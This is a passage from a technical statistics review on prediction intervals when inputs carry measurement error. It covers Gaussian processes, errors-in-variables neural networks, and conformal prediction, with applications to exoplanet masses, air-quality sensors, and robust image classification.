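An exact observation at a distance d = 2 from the target is almost useless, because its correlation with the target is only 0.02. If its location is uncertain, it may have been taken close to the target, and the average correlation rises to 0.21 when the displacement variance is 3.5. Location uncertainty can only make a nearby observation less useful. For a single observation, a small displacement helps when βd² exceeds half the number of dimensions.

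Rahman and Taskin extend this result to any number of observations, with or without outcome noise. Let S be the weighted sum of outcomes that predicts the target T. The mean squared error is

Var(T) − 2 Cov(S, T) + Var(S).

Displacement changes the last two terms. Rahman and Taskin keep the weights that are best for exact locations and calculate how fast each term changes as the displacement variance increases from zero. A small displacement reduces the error if twice the rise in covariance with the target exceeds the rise in the variance of the sum. Adjusting the weights has a negligible effect when the displacement is very small.

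A small random displacement raises the average covariance where the covariance function curves upwards and lowers it where the function curves downwards. The covariance exp(−d/ℓ) curves upwards at every distance above zero, and Rahman and Taskin prove that with this covariance in one dimension, a small displacement always improves prediction if the recorded locations are distinct and the target is not one of them. The covariance exp(−βd²) curves downwards at short distances, so for a small displacement to help, observations must be far enough apart and far enough from the target. For a regular time series with this covariance, a small displacement in time improves any forecast at least one step past the last observation if neighbouring observations have a correlation of about 0.27 or less.

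The benefit disappears when displacements become very large, because the observations then contain no information about the target. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the covariance parameters, the outcome noise and the distribution of the displacements. When Rahman and Taskin estimated the covariance parameters in simulations, the improvement persisted in some configurations and disappeared in others. They advise against using the result to justify adding input error deliberately. The theorem concerns point predictions, and they did not examine interval coverage.

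The result is consistent with the earlier finding that input error adds to the variance of a new outcome, because that finding applied to a new case with a noisy input. Here only the training locations are displaced, and the new location is exact.

Displacement around a recorded location is Berkson error, but Cervone and Pillai write that the problem is neither classical nor Berkson. They reason that moving a location changes its outcome by an amount that depends on the surrounding surface, so the changes at neighbouring recorded locations are correlated rather than independent noise.

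The distinction also affects applications. Rahman and Taskin mention animal tags with GPS error and health surveys that shift household coordinates to protect privacy. In both cases the recorded location is the true one plus an error, so the error is classical. If true locations are spread evenly over an area much larger than the errors, the two kinds of error have nearly the same effect. But if households cluster in villages, a household recorded in an empty field is probably in the nearest village, and a model that centres the true location on the recorded one doesn't account for this.

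### Treating each input as a distribution

Luo and colleagues motivate their method with a proposition that an interval which ignores input noise undercovers. This proposition is equivalent to the earlier coverage formula for Berkson error. It assumes a linear function and uses the interval Y ± 1.96σ for the function's value at the nominal input, where Y is an observed outcome and σ is the known standard deviation of the scatter.

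This does not show that a fitted Gaussian process undercovers. Its interval is centred on a curve estimated from many outcomes, and its noise variance is usually estimated from the same data, so the variance estimate already includes the effect of input error.

Luo and colleagues represent each input by a cloud of readings and compare clouds using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that points must move to turn one cloud into the other. In one dimension, with equal numbers of points, the calculation amounts to sorting both clouds and pairing their points in order. The covariance between two outcomes falls exponentially with a power of this distance. For several inputs, Luo and colleagues multiply the covariances for the separate dimensions, which they call the projected version.

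One common squared distance between two normally distributed inputs in one dimension is the squared difference in their means plus the squared difference in their standard deviations. If all inputs have the same standard deviation, only the means matter, and the method becomes an ordinary Gaussian process on the means. If the standard deviations vary, unusually noisy and unusually precise inputs are both far from the training data, so both get wider intervals, even though a precise input should allow a narrower one.

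In four of their seven synthetic tests, the readings are scattered around a true input that determines the outcome. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained a new outcome. The uncertain-input process is an earlier method that averages predictions over a normal distribution for the input.

| Test | Ordinary process on cloud averages | Wasserstein | Projected Wasserstein | Uncertain-input process |
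|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, noise increasing with the input | 65% | 97% | 97% | 57% |
| Two inputs, noise mainly along a diagonal | 68% | 98% | 95% | 15% |
| Five inputs | 78% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Ten inputs | 26% | 69% | 70% | 68% |

In the other three tests, the outcome depends on properties of the cloud itself, such as its spread, so the variation in the readings is part of the input rather than error.

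The Wasserstein methods had much better coverage than the ordinary Gaussian process, but their intervals were wider than necessary in the first two tests, and their coverage was still too low with ten inputs. Judging from the reported percentages, the test sets had only about 40 to 80 cases, so a coverage figure near 90% has a standard error of three to five points.

Noisy inputs alone don't explain the ordinary process's low coverage, since the training and test inputs had the same kind of noise. Luo and colleagues compute the intervals from the posterior standard deviation, and their formula for it leaves out the noise variance. If the experiments used that formula, the intervals were for the true function and would tend to miss new outcomes even with exact inputs. Poor estimates of the covariance parameters could also lower coverage.

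The accelerator test supports this caution. The data came from 500 settings of five magnets, and the outcome was a measure of beam quality. Luo and colleagues held out 100 settings and simulated clouds around the recorded magnet strengths with a tolerance of 5% or 0.5%. For new outcomes, nominal 90% intervals from the ordinary process with the covariance exp(−βd²) covered 91% and 92%, respectively, so ignoring input noise did not cause undercoverage here. The projected Wasserstein intervals covered 98% at both tolerances, with larger prediction errors. The uncertain-input process was the most accurate and covered 86% and 92%.

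In the third test, the inputs were the paths of ocean drifters, which are floating buoys, and the outcome was the average sea surface temperature along each path. Luo and colleagues trained on one year and tested on another, for every pair of years from 1987 to 2022. The Wasserstein process had low errors across years, while the ordinary process did badly when trained on recent years and tested on older ones. The researchers scored the whole predictive distribution but did not report coverage. The spread in a drifter's path also comes mostly from the buoy's movement, so the test is better evidence about representing paths than about measurement error.

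### Neural networks

*Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (Martin and Elster, 2021) adapts neural networks to noisy inputs. During training, the method draws several plausible true inputs around each reading and scores the network by the probability it gives the observed outcome, averaged over those inputs. To predict, it repeatedly draws a plausible true input and switches off random parts of the network. The interval extends 1.96 standard deviations of the resulting predictions either side of their mean. It accounts for uncertainty about the network and the input but not for the scatter of outcomes around the true function, so it is meant to cover the function itself.

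They tested the method on a curve shaped like a Mexican hat, with 300 training cases, and on a modified polynomial in five inputs, with 100,000 training cases. The scatter had a standard deviation of 0.3. The table gives the typical error in predicting noisy outcomes and how often nominal 95% intervals covered the true function.

| Function | Standard deviation of input error | Typical error, ordinary network | Typical error, corrected network | Coverage, ordinary network | Coverage, corrected network |
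|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 90% | 97% |
| Mexican hat | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 82% | 93% |
| Mexican hat | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 72% | 91% |
| Polynomial | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 80% | 96% |
| Polynomial | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 63% | 92% |
| Polynomial | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 42% | 79% |

The correction hardly changed the predictions but greatly improved coverage of the true function. However, the ordinary network's interval allowed only for uncertainty about the network itself, much like a confidence interval, so it was bound to miss the function's value at the true input when the reading was wrong. An interval for a new outcome would also include the network's estimated noise variance, but Martin and Elster do not report the coverage of such intervals.

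When training was free to estimate the input error, the estimate often went to zero. They therefore fix the ratio of the input error's standard deviation to that of the scatter. In the running example the correct ratio is 1. With unlimited data and no assumption about how common each true input is, a straight-line version of their method would have a slope of 1.6 and a total variance of 4.2 at any ratio. The ratio would affect only how the 4.2 is divided between input error and scatter. A nominal 95% interval for 2X would cover it 84% of the time with a ratio of 0.5, 94% with the correct ratio and 97% with a ratio of 2. An interval for a new outcome would have 95% coverage in all three cases. An interval for the true function therefore depends on outside information about the ratio, which an interval for a new outcome does not need.

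In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) tested whether neural networks estimate the noise level correctly. They compared deep ensembles, which combine ten networks that each predict a mean and a variance, with deep evidential regression, in which one network predicts the parameters of a distribution over means and variances. The data were points on straight lines and simulated galaxy images of 32 by 32 pixels. For the images, the outcome was the sum of the pixel values. They added noise to either the inputs or the outcomes and calculated how much the input noise should affect the outcome. When the noise is independent across an image's 1,024 pixels, its standard deviation in the sum is 32 times that in a single pixel.

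The ensembles and evidential regression both predicted more uncertainty when the noise was greater. An estimate passed if it differed from the correct value by no more than one standard deviation of the estimates across test cases. The ensembles passed in seven of twelve experiments and evidential regression in two. Both did worst on images with the most input noise. The test compares noise levels, so it does not measure coverage of the true function or of new outcomes.

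The image result can also be interpreted another way. A network that learns where a galaxy's light usually falls can ignore noise in the empty pixels and estimate the total light more accurately than by adding up every pixel. Its correct uncertainty would then be lower than the value Nevin and colleagues calculated. Counting how many held-out outcomes fall inside the intervals would avoid this problem, because it doesn't require a theoretical value for the noise.

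More flexible networks cannot remove the effect of input noise. Rahman and Taskin cite a result by Spicker and colleagues (2025) that independent error added to the inputs raises the lowest mean squared error a model can achieve on new cases, even when the model takes the error's distribution into account. Spicker and colleagues also examined the loss of accuracy in neural networks and linear regression. In the running example, the outcome's variance given a single reading is 4.2, so no network using single readings can achieve a lower mean squared error, however much data it has. This limit applies to accuracy, so a network that reaches it can still give calibrated intervals for new outcomes if they are wide enough.

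## Conformal prediction with noisy inputs

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by ranking a model's errors on cases left out of its training. It needs no model of the measurement error and no assumption that outcomes are normal. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the pairs of readings and outcomes at random into a training set and n held-out pairs.
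2. Fit any model f to the training set.
3. Compute the absolute residual |Y − f(W)| for each held-out pair.
4. Sort these residuals from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
5. At a new reading w, report the interval f(w) ± q.

With 99 held-out pairs and a 95% interval, k is 95, so the half-width is the fifth-largest residual. With fewer than 19 held-out pairs, k is larger than n and the interval is infinitely wide.

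### Why the input noise does not matter

Suppose that the held-out pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, as they are when all of them are random draws from one population. The proof of coverage then takes three steps:

- Training ends before the held-out pairs come into use, so the same function turns every pair into a residual. The n + 1 residuals are therefore exchangeable too.
- If no two residuals are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
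- The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new residual is no larger than q, which means that its rank is at most k. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact coverage probability. It is 95% with 99 held-out pairs and 95.05% with 100, so the intervals are very little wider than necessary. Ties between residuals can only raise the coverage.

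The argument does not involve the true input. If the same process generates every case's true input, error and scatter, the pairs of readings and outcomes are exchangeable. The error can be classical, Berkson, differential, skewed or biased. It can also vary in size from case to case, provided the mix of noisy and precise readings is the same among held-out and new cases. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) applies the same reasoning to outcomes that are whole distributions, observed only through finite samples.

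*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee also holds when the model fits the data extremely poorly. In the running example, the half-width approaches 4.02 for the direct fit, 1.6W, 4.38 for 2W, and 12.1 for the absurd prediction −W. All three intervals have 95% coverage, so a better model narrows the interval without changing its coverage.

### What the guarantee leaves out

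The 95% coverage is an average over new cases and over the held-out samples the analyst might have drawn. Coverage varies from one held-out sample to another, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for samples of 99 pairs and 0.7 for samples of 999. A width estimated from a model of the measurement error, like Jiang and Ma's, may vary less between samples.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over inputs, not at each one. A conformal interval of constant width still undercovers at extreme readings in the quadratic example and at extreme true inputs in the linear one. Dividing each residual by an estimate of its typical size before ranking makes the interval wider where outcomes are more variable. That estimate can use a reading's standard error or the number of observations behind the reading. This scaling often improves coverage at particular readings, but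 coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the sensor or the population changes, because the new pairs are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. Coverage then changes just as it does for an interval computed from a formula.

### Predicting the masses of exoplanets

Astronomers can estimate a planet's radius from how much it dims its star when it passes in front, but its mass usually takes further observations. Giertych and colleagues report that just under 2,800 of the roughly 3,300 small planets confirmed by the TESS satellite had no mass estimate in December 2024. The radii and masses that do exist have errors of very different sizes. To make cases comparable, they divide each squared residual by its expected size:

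(Y − μ(W))² / (σ² + σ_Y² + μ′(X)²σ_U²).

Here μ is the curve relating outcome to true input, μ′ is its slope, and σ_Y² is the variance of the measurement error in the outcome. The last term in the denominator is the contribution of input error, scaled by the slope, so the same prediction error counts for less when the radius is more uncertain. In the running example the denominator is 5, the variance of outcomes around 2W.

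They use full conformal prediction, which doesn't set any data aside. For each possible outcome of the new case, the computer adds the case to the data with that outcome. It then leaves out each case in turn, refits the curve to the rest, and calculates the omitted case's score. The outcome belongs in the 95% set if more than 5% of the scores are at least as large as the new case's score. Giertych and colleagues warn that this refitting can become infeasible with very large datasets.

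Dividing by the variance makes scores comparable only if the residuals' distributions have the same shape. Giertych and colleagues therefore assume that the scatter and the two measurement errors jointly follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal and the heavy-tailed t-distribution. Any weighted sum of the three then has a distribution of the same shape. The analyst need not know which elliptical distribution applies, as long as it is the same for every case. But unless that distribution is normal, the scatter and errors cannot be independent. With a t-distribution, a planet with an unusually large radius error would also tend to lie unusually far from the curve. It is hard to see why a telescope's error would be related to real differences between planets.

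The method also relies on several approximations. The formula replaces the curve with its tangent, which fails when the reading and the true input lie on opposite sides of a bend. The method sets each measurement variance to the midpoint of its known bounds and estimates the curve, the scatter and each true input from the data. Giertych and colleagues therefore describe the scaled residuals as only approximately exchangeable.

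Their simulations used 100 training cases, repeated 300 times, with true inputs spread evenly between 0 and 40. The outcome followed a line with three segments, whose slope was 5 up to an input of 10, 9 from there to 25, and 16 above 25. The input error had a standard deviation of 26% of the true input, enough to move the outcome by 6.5 at an input of 5 and by 166 at an input of 40. The scatter was constant in some runs and grew with the input in others, and the errors were normal, t-distributed or from another heavy-tailed family. Overall coverage matched the stated level throughout the range they tried. To correct coverage in the first segment, they ranked each new case only against cases in the same segment.

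They then fitted the curve to 698 of 998 planets with recorded radii and masses and tested the intervals on the other 300, again ranking within each stretch. The table shows the coverage of the 95% intervals.

| Radius, in Earth radii | Test planets | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 22 | 95% |
| 1.5 to 3.84 | 73 | 97% |
| 3.84 to 8 | 22 | 100% |
| 8 to 13 | 88 | 99% |
| Above 13 | 95 | 99% |

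In total, the intervals contained 295 of the 300 recorded masses, or 98%.

Neither test provides much evidence about the elliptical assumption. The training and test cases, including their error variances, were drawn at random from the same source, so the original pairs were exchangeable. The standard proof then guarantees overall coverage for any score that treats all cases alike, even if the errors aren't elliptical and the tangent approximation is poor. The assumption would matter for a new planet whose errors are unlike those in the data, but Giertych and colleagues did not test that case.

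They also report no interval widths, and their published formulas could produce very wide intervals. The method estimates the combined variance of the scatter and the outcome error separately for each case, using that case's own squared residual. A large residual therefore increases both the numerator and the denominator of the score. With the true slope and error variance of the running example, a residual of 3 gets a score of about 2.25, but a residual of 20 gets only 1.01. More than a third of ordinary cases would score higher than 1.01, so the 95% set would include an outcome 20 away from the line. Estimating the scatter from many cases pooled together would avoid this.

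The coverage figures are for the logarithm of the recorded mass, not the true mass. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder et al., 2024) finds that intervals based on noisy outcomes cover the true outcomes at least as often as intended when the noise spreads the outcomes out. For example, in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise* (Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer, 2025), where the task was to predict people's ages from chest X-rays, noise in the held-out ages lengthened 90% intervals from 0.58 to 0.95 and raised coverage of the true ages to 96%. Input noise can raise or lower coverage, depending on whether the new readings are cleaner or noisier than the held-out ones.

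Mass predictions are most needed for planets without mass estimates, which also differ from the planets in the test. All 998 test planets had a recorded mass at least three times its standard error. At a given radius, a light planet is less likely to meet that requirement than a heavy one, so planets without mass estimates are probably lighter than the intervals imply.

### A stable sensor in a changing population

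Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, tries to correct for a change of population when no outcomes from the new population are available. The analyst has sensor readings and reference concentrations of a pollutant from the original population, but only sensor readings from the new one. Weather conditions, which Choi calls the context, are known in both. The central assumption is

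p(w | y, c) = q(w | y, c),

where p and q are the densities in the original and new populations, w is the reading, y the outcome and c the context. In other words, at a given concentration in given weather, the sensor responds as it did before. The frequency of each type of weather can change, and so can the concentrations that occur in it.

This is like the earlier case of a shift in the true inputs, except that the outcome is now the quantity the sensor measures. If the outcome has scatter of its own, the assumption can fail even though the sensor has not changed. In the running example, cases with an outcome of 8 have an average reading of 3.76 in the original population, but 4 in a population whose true inputs average 4. Choi raises the same concern about reference instruments with measurement error.

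The method has four steps:

1. Use the original data to estimate how readings depend on the outcome in each context.
2. Consider a range of possible outcome distributions for the new population, work out the readings each would produce, and choose the one that makes the actual new readings most probable.
3. Give each held-out case from the original population a weight equal to how much more common its outcome and context are in the new population.
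4. Adjust the predictions to the new outcome distribution, and set the width from the weighted residuals.

If a sensor's reading is twice the outcome plus noise with mean zero, and the new readings average 2, the matching step gives an average of 1 for the new outcomes. With the true weights, a weighted version of the rank argument guarantees coverage. Choi's experiments use a simpler rule for the width, which can reduce coverage slightly when a few cases have much of the total weight.

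A good fit to the new readings cannot show that the sensor is stable. Suppose the reading is the outcome plus noise, both with variance 1, and the average reading rises from 0 to 2. If the sensor is stable, the average outcome is now 2, and the best prediction at a reading of w is w/2 + 1. If instead the distribution of outcomes at each reading has stayed the same, the average outcome is 1 and the best prediction is still w/2. Choi shows that these two explanations fit the new readings equally well. An offset of 2 in the sensor would also fit them, and the best prediction would then be w/2 − 1.

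Estimating the correction also costs coverage. Suppose that only the mean of the outcomes has changed, all the other quantities are known, and the variables are normal. Let the average reading rise by b for each unit of the outcome, let the outcomes have variance v, and let the sensor noise have variance σ_U². If the analyst estimates the new mean from m readings, coverage is

2Φ(z / √(1 + σ_U²/(mb²v))) − 1,

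where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The added term is the variance due to the estimated mean, as a fraction of the variance that the prediction would have anyway. It is small when the sensor is informative, because the new case's own reading corrects most of the error in the estimated mean. For predicting the true input in the running example, ten new readings would be enough for 94.7% coverage.

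Choi's own example has a much weaker sensor, with b = 0.25 and both variances equal to 1, which gives a reliability ratio of about 0.06. Estimating only the mean from 2,000 new readings lowers the coverage of a 90% interval to 89.9%, but estimating the variance of the outcomes as well lowers it to 83.9%. To estimate that variance, the analyst subtracts the noise variance of 1 from a total of about 1.06 and multiplies the remainder by 16, which greatly magnifies any error. This loss of coverage occurs even if the population has not changed, and held-out cases from the original population cannot remove it. When Choi increased the number of held-out cases from 1,500 to 96,000, coverage rose by only a quarter of a percentage point.

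### Experiments with simulated and real air sensors

Choi's main simulation has two contexts. The average outcome falls by 1 in the first and rises by 1 in the second, and the second becomes more common. The table gives results for 90% intervals, averaged over 200 repetitions with 2,000 training pairs, 2,000 new readings and 6,000 held-out pairs.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
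| Ordinary split conformal | 80.9% | 2.33 |
| Weights based on readings and context | 84.6% | 2.52 |
| Stable sensor, context ignored | 90.0% | 2.75 |
| Stable sensor, one shift for both contexts | 83.9% | 2.52 |
| Stable sensor, separate shifts, weights only | 90.2% | 2.90 |
| Stable sensor, separate shifts, weights and predictions | 90.0% | 2.52 |
| True correction known | 90.0% | 2.52 |

The full method does as well as if the analyst knew the true correction. Weighting by the readings and context produces intervals of the same length but puts them in the wrong place. Adjusting the predictions shortens the intervals by 13% compared with adjusting only the weights.

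A shared shift is sometimes better than separate ones. Estimating a separate shift for each of K contexts multiplies the loss of coverage by about K, but a shared shift is wrong wherever the contexts differ. In a simulation with 16 contexts, 2,000 new readings, a fairly weak sensor and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 in each context, sharing gave better coverage when the true shifts had a standard deviation below about 0.19.

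Choi then used 7,344 hourly records from five air sensors to predict the logarithm of carbon monoxide concentration, with four contexts defined by temperature and humidity. For the controlled shifts, Choi selected cases by concentration and weather, which cannot change how the sensors respond. For the other comparisons, Choi trained on one period and predicted another. The last column is a benchmark that keeps the original predictions but sets the interval width using known outcomes from the new period. Each entry is the coverage of 90% intervals, with the average length in parentheses.

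| Change | Ordinary split conformal | Weights based on readings and context | Stable sensor | Width from new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% (0.77) | 90% (0.77) | 89% (0.77) | – |
| Controlled, weather only | 88% (0.75) | 89% (0.81) | 90% (0.83) | – |
| Controlled, weather and concentration | 86% (0.68) | 89% (0.75) | 90% (0.85) | – |
| Weekdays to weekends | 87% (0.77) | 89% (0.85) | 89% (0.93) | 89% (0.88) |
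| Spring to autumn 2004 | 75% (0.54) | 73% (0.51) | 71% (0.50) | 90% (0.86) |
| Spring 2004 to March and early April 2005 | 44% (0.37) | 45% (0.39) | 49% (0.48) | 89% (1.29) |

The correction works when the assumption holds by design. From spring to autumn it makes coverage slightly worse than no correction, and from one year to the next its intervals miss about half the outcomes. The dataset's documentation reports that the sensors drifted, which would violate the assumption. Another possible cause is that weather can change within a context, since "above 20°C" covers both mild and very hot days, and this would alter the response of even an unchanged sensor. Choi also mentions errors in the model, dependence between successive hours, and too little overlap between the two periods, and says that the results cannot separate these explanations.

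As the last column shows, using known outcomes from some days in the new period restored coverage to about 90%, even with the old predictions. But the year-over-year intervals then had to be 2.7 times as long as those from the stable-sensor method, so refitting the model to the new outcomes would probably have been worthwhile too.

### Protection against bounded input errors

Robust conformal methods deal with inputs that somebody may have altered after the analyst set the width. They assume nothing about how likely each alteration is, only that its size does not exceed some radius r. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, propose a version that runs the model only once per input. It works as follows:

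1. Add random normal noise with standard deviation s to each held-out input, and compute the scores from these noisier inputs.
2. Replace the stated level 1 − α with a higher one, and take the corresponding quantile of the scores.
3. Add the same kind of noise to the new input and build the prediction set from it.

The added noise blurs the difference between an original input and an altered one. If the set contains the outcome with probability β at the original input, then at any input within distance r the probability is at least

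Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/s).

The analyst has to aim for 96.3% coverage to guarantee 90% when s = 0.5 and r = 0.25. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the alteration knowing the true outcome, but not if the adversary also knows the noise that the method will add.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method mainly on images, where the prediction is a set of possible labels. The table shows the trade-off involved in a 90% guarantee for CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, with s = 0.5. The radius is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

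| Radius r | Level required | Coverage of unaltered images | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 92.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 100% | 10 |

At a radius of 0.75, the set contains all ten labels, so it gives no information about the image. This is partly because the held-out sample has about 205 images, and a level of 99.7% requires at least 369. The sets were about as small as those from an earlier robust method that runs the model around 100 times per image, but computing them for 5,000 larger images took under three minutes instead of almost six hours. A drawback is that the set for a given image varies more with the random noise.

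According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the same proof covers prediction intervals for numerical outcomes. In the running example, suppose new readings may be off by up to 1 in addition to their usual error. With s = 1, the refitted line is 1.33W, the level rises from 95% to 99.6%, and the half-width grows from 4.0 to 7.2. Someone who knows that the direct fit has a slope of 1.6 could add 1.6 to its half-width, giving 5.6. The general method gives a wider interval because its bound has to hold for any model, including one whose predictions jump when the input barely changes.

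Robust methods make intervals wider than ordinary measurement error requires. If the held-out readings contain the same random error as the new ones, their residuals already include its effect, so the interval needs no extra width. Even if the new readings have extra error, a worst-case bound is too wide because it assumes every error pushes the prediction away from the outcome, while about half of random errors push it closer. For example, if the extra error is normal with variance 1, the direct fit's interval would have to widen to ±5.1 for 95% coverage overall. No finite radius contains every normal error, but a radius of 3 contains 99.7% of them, and protecting the direct fit against the worst error within that radius would require ±8.8.
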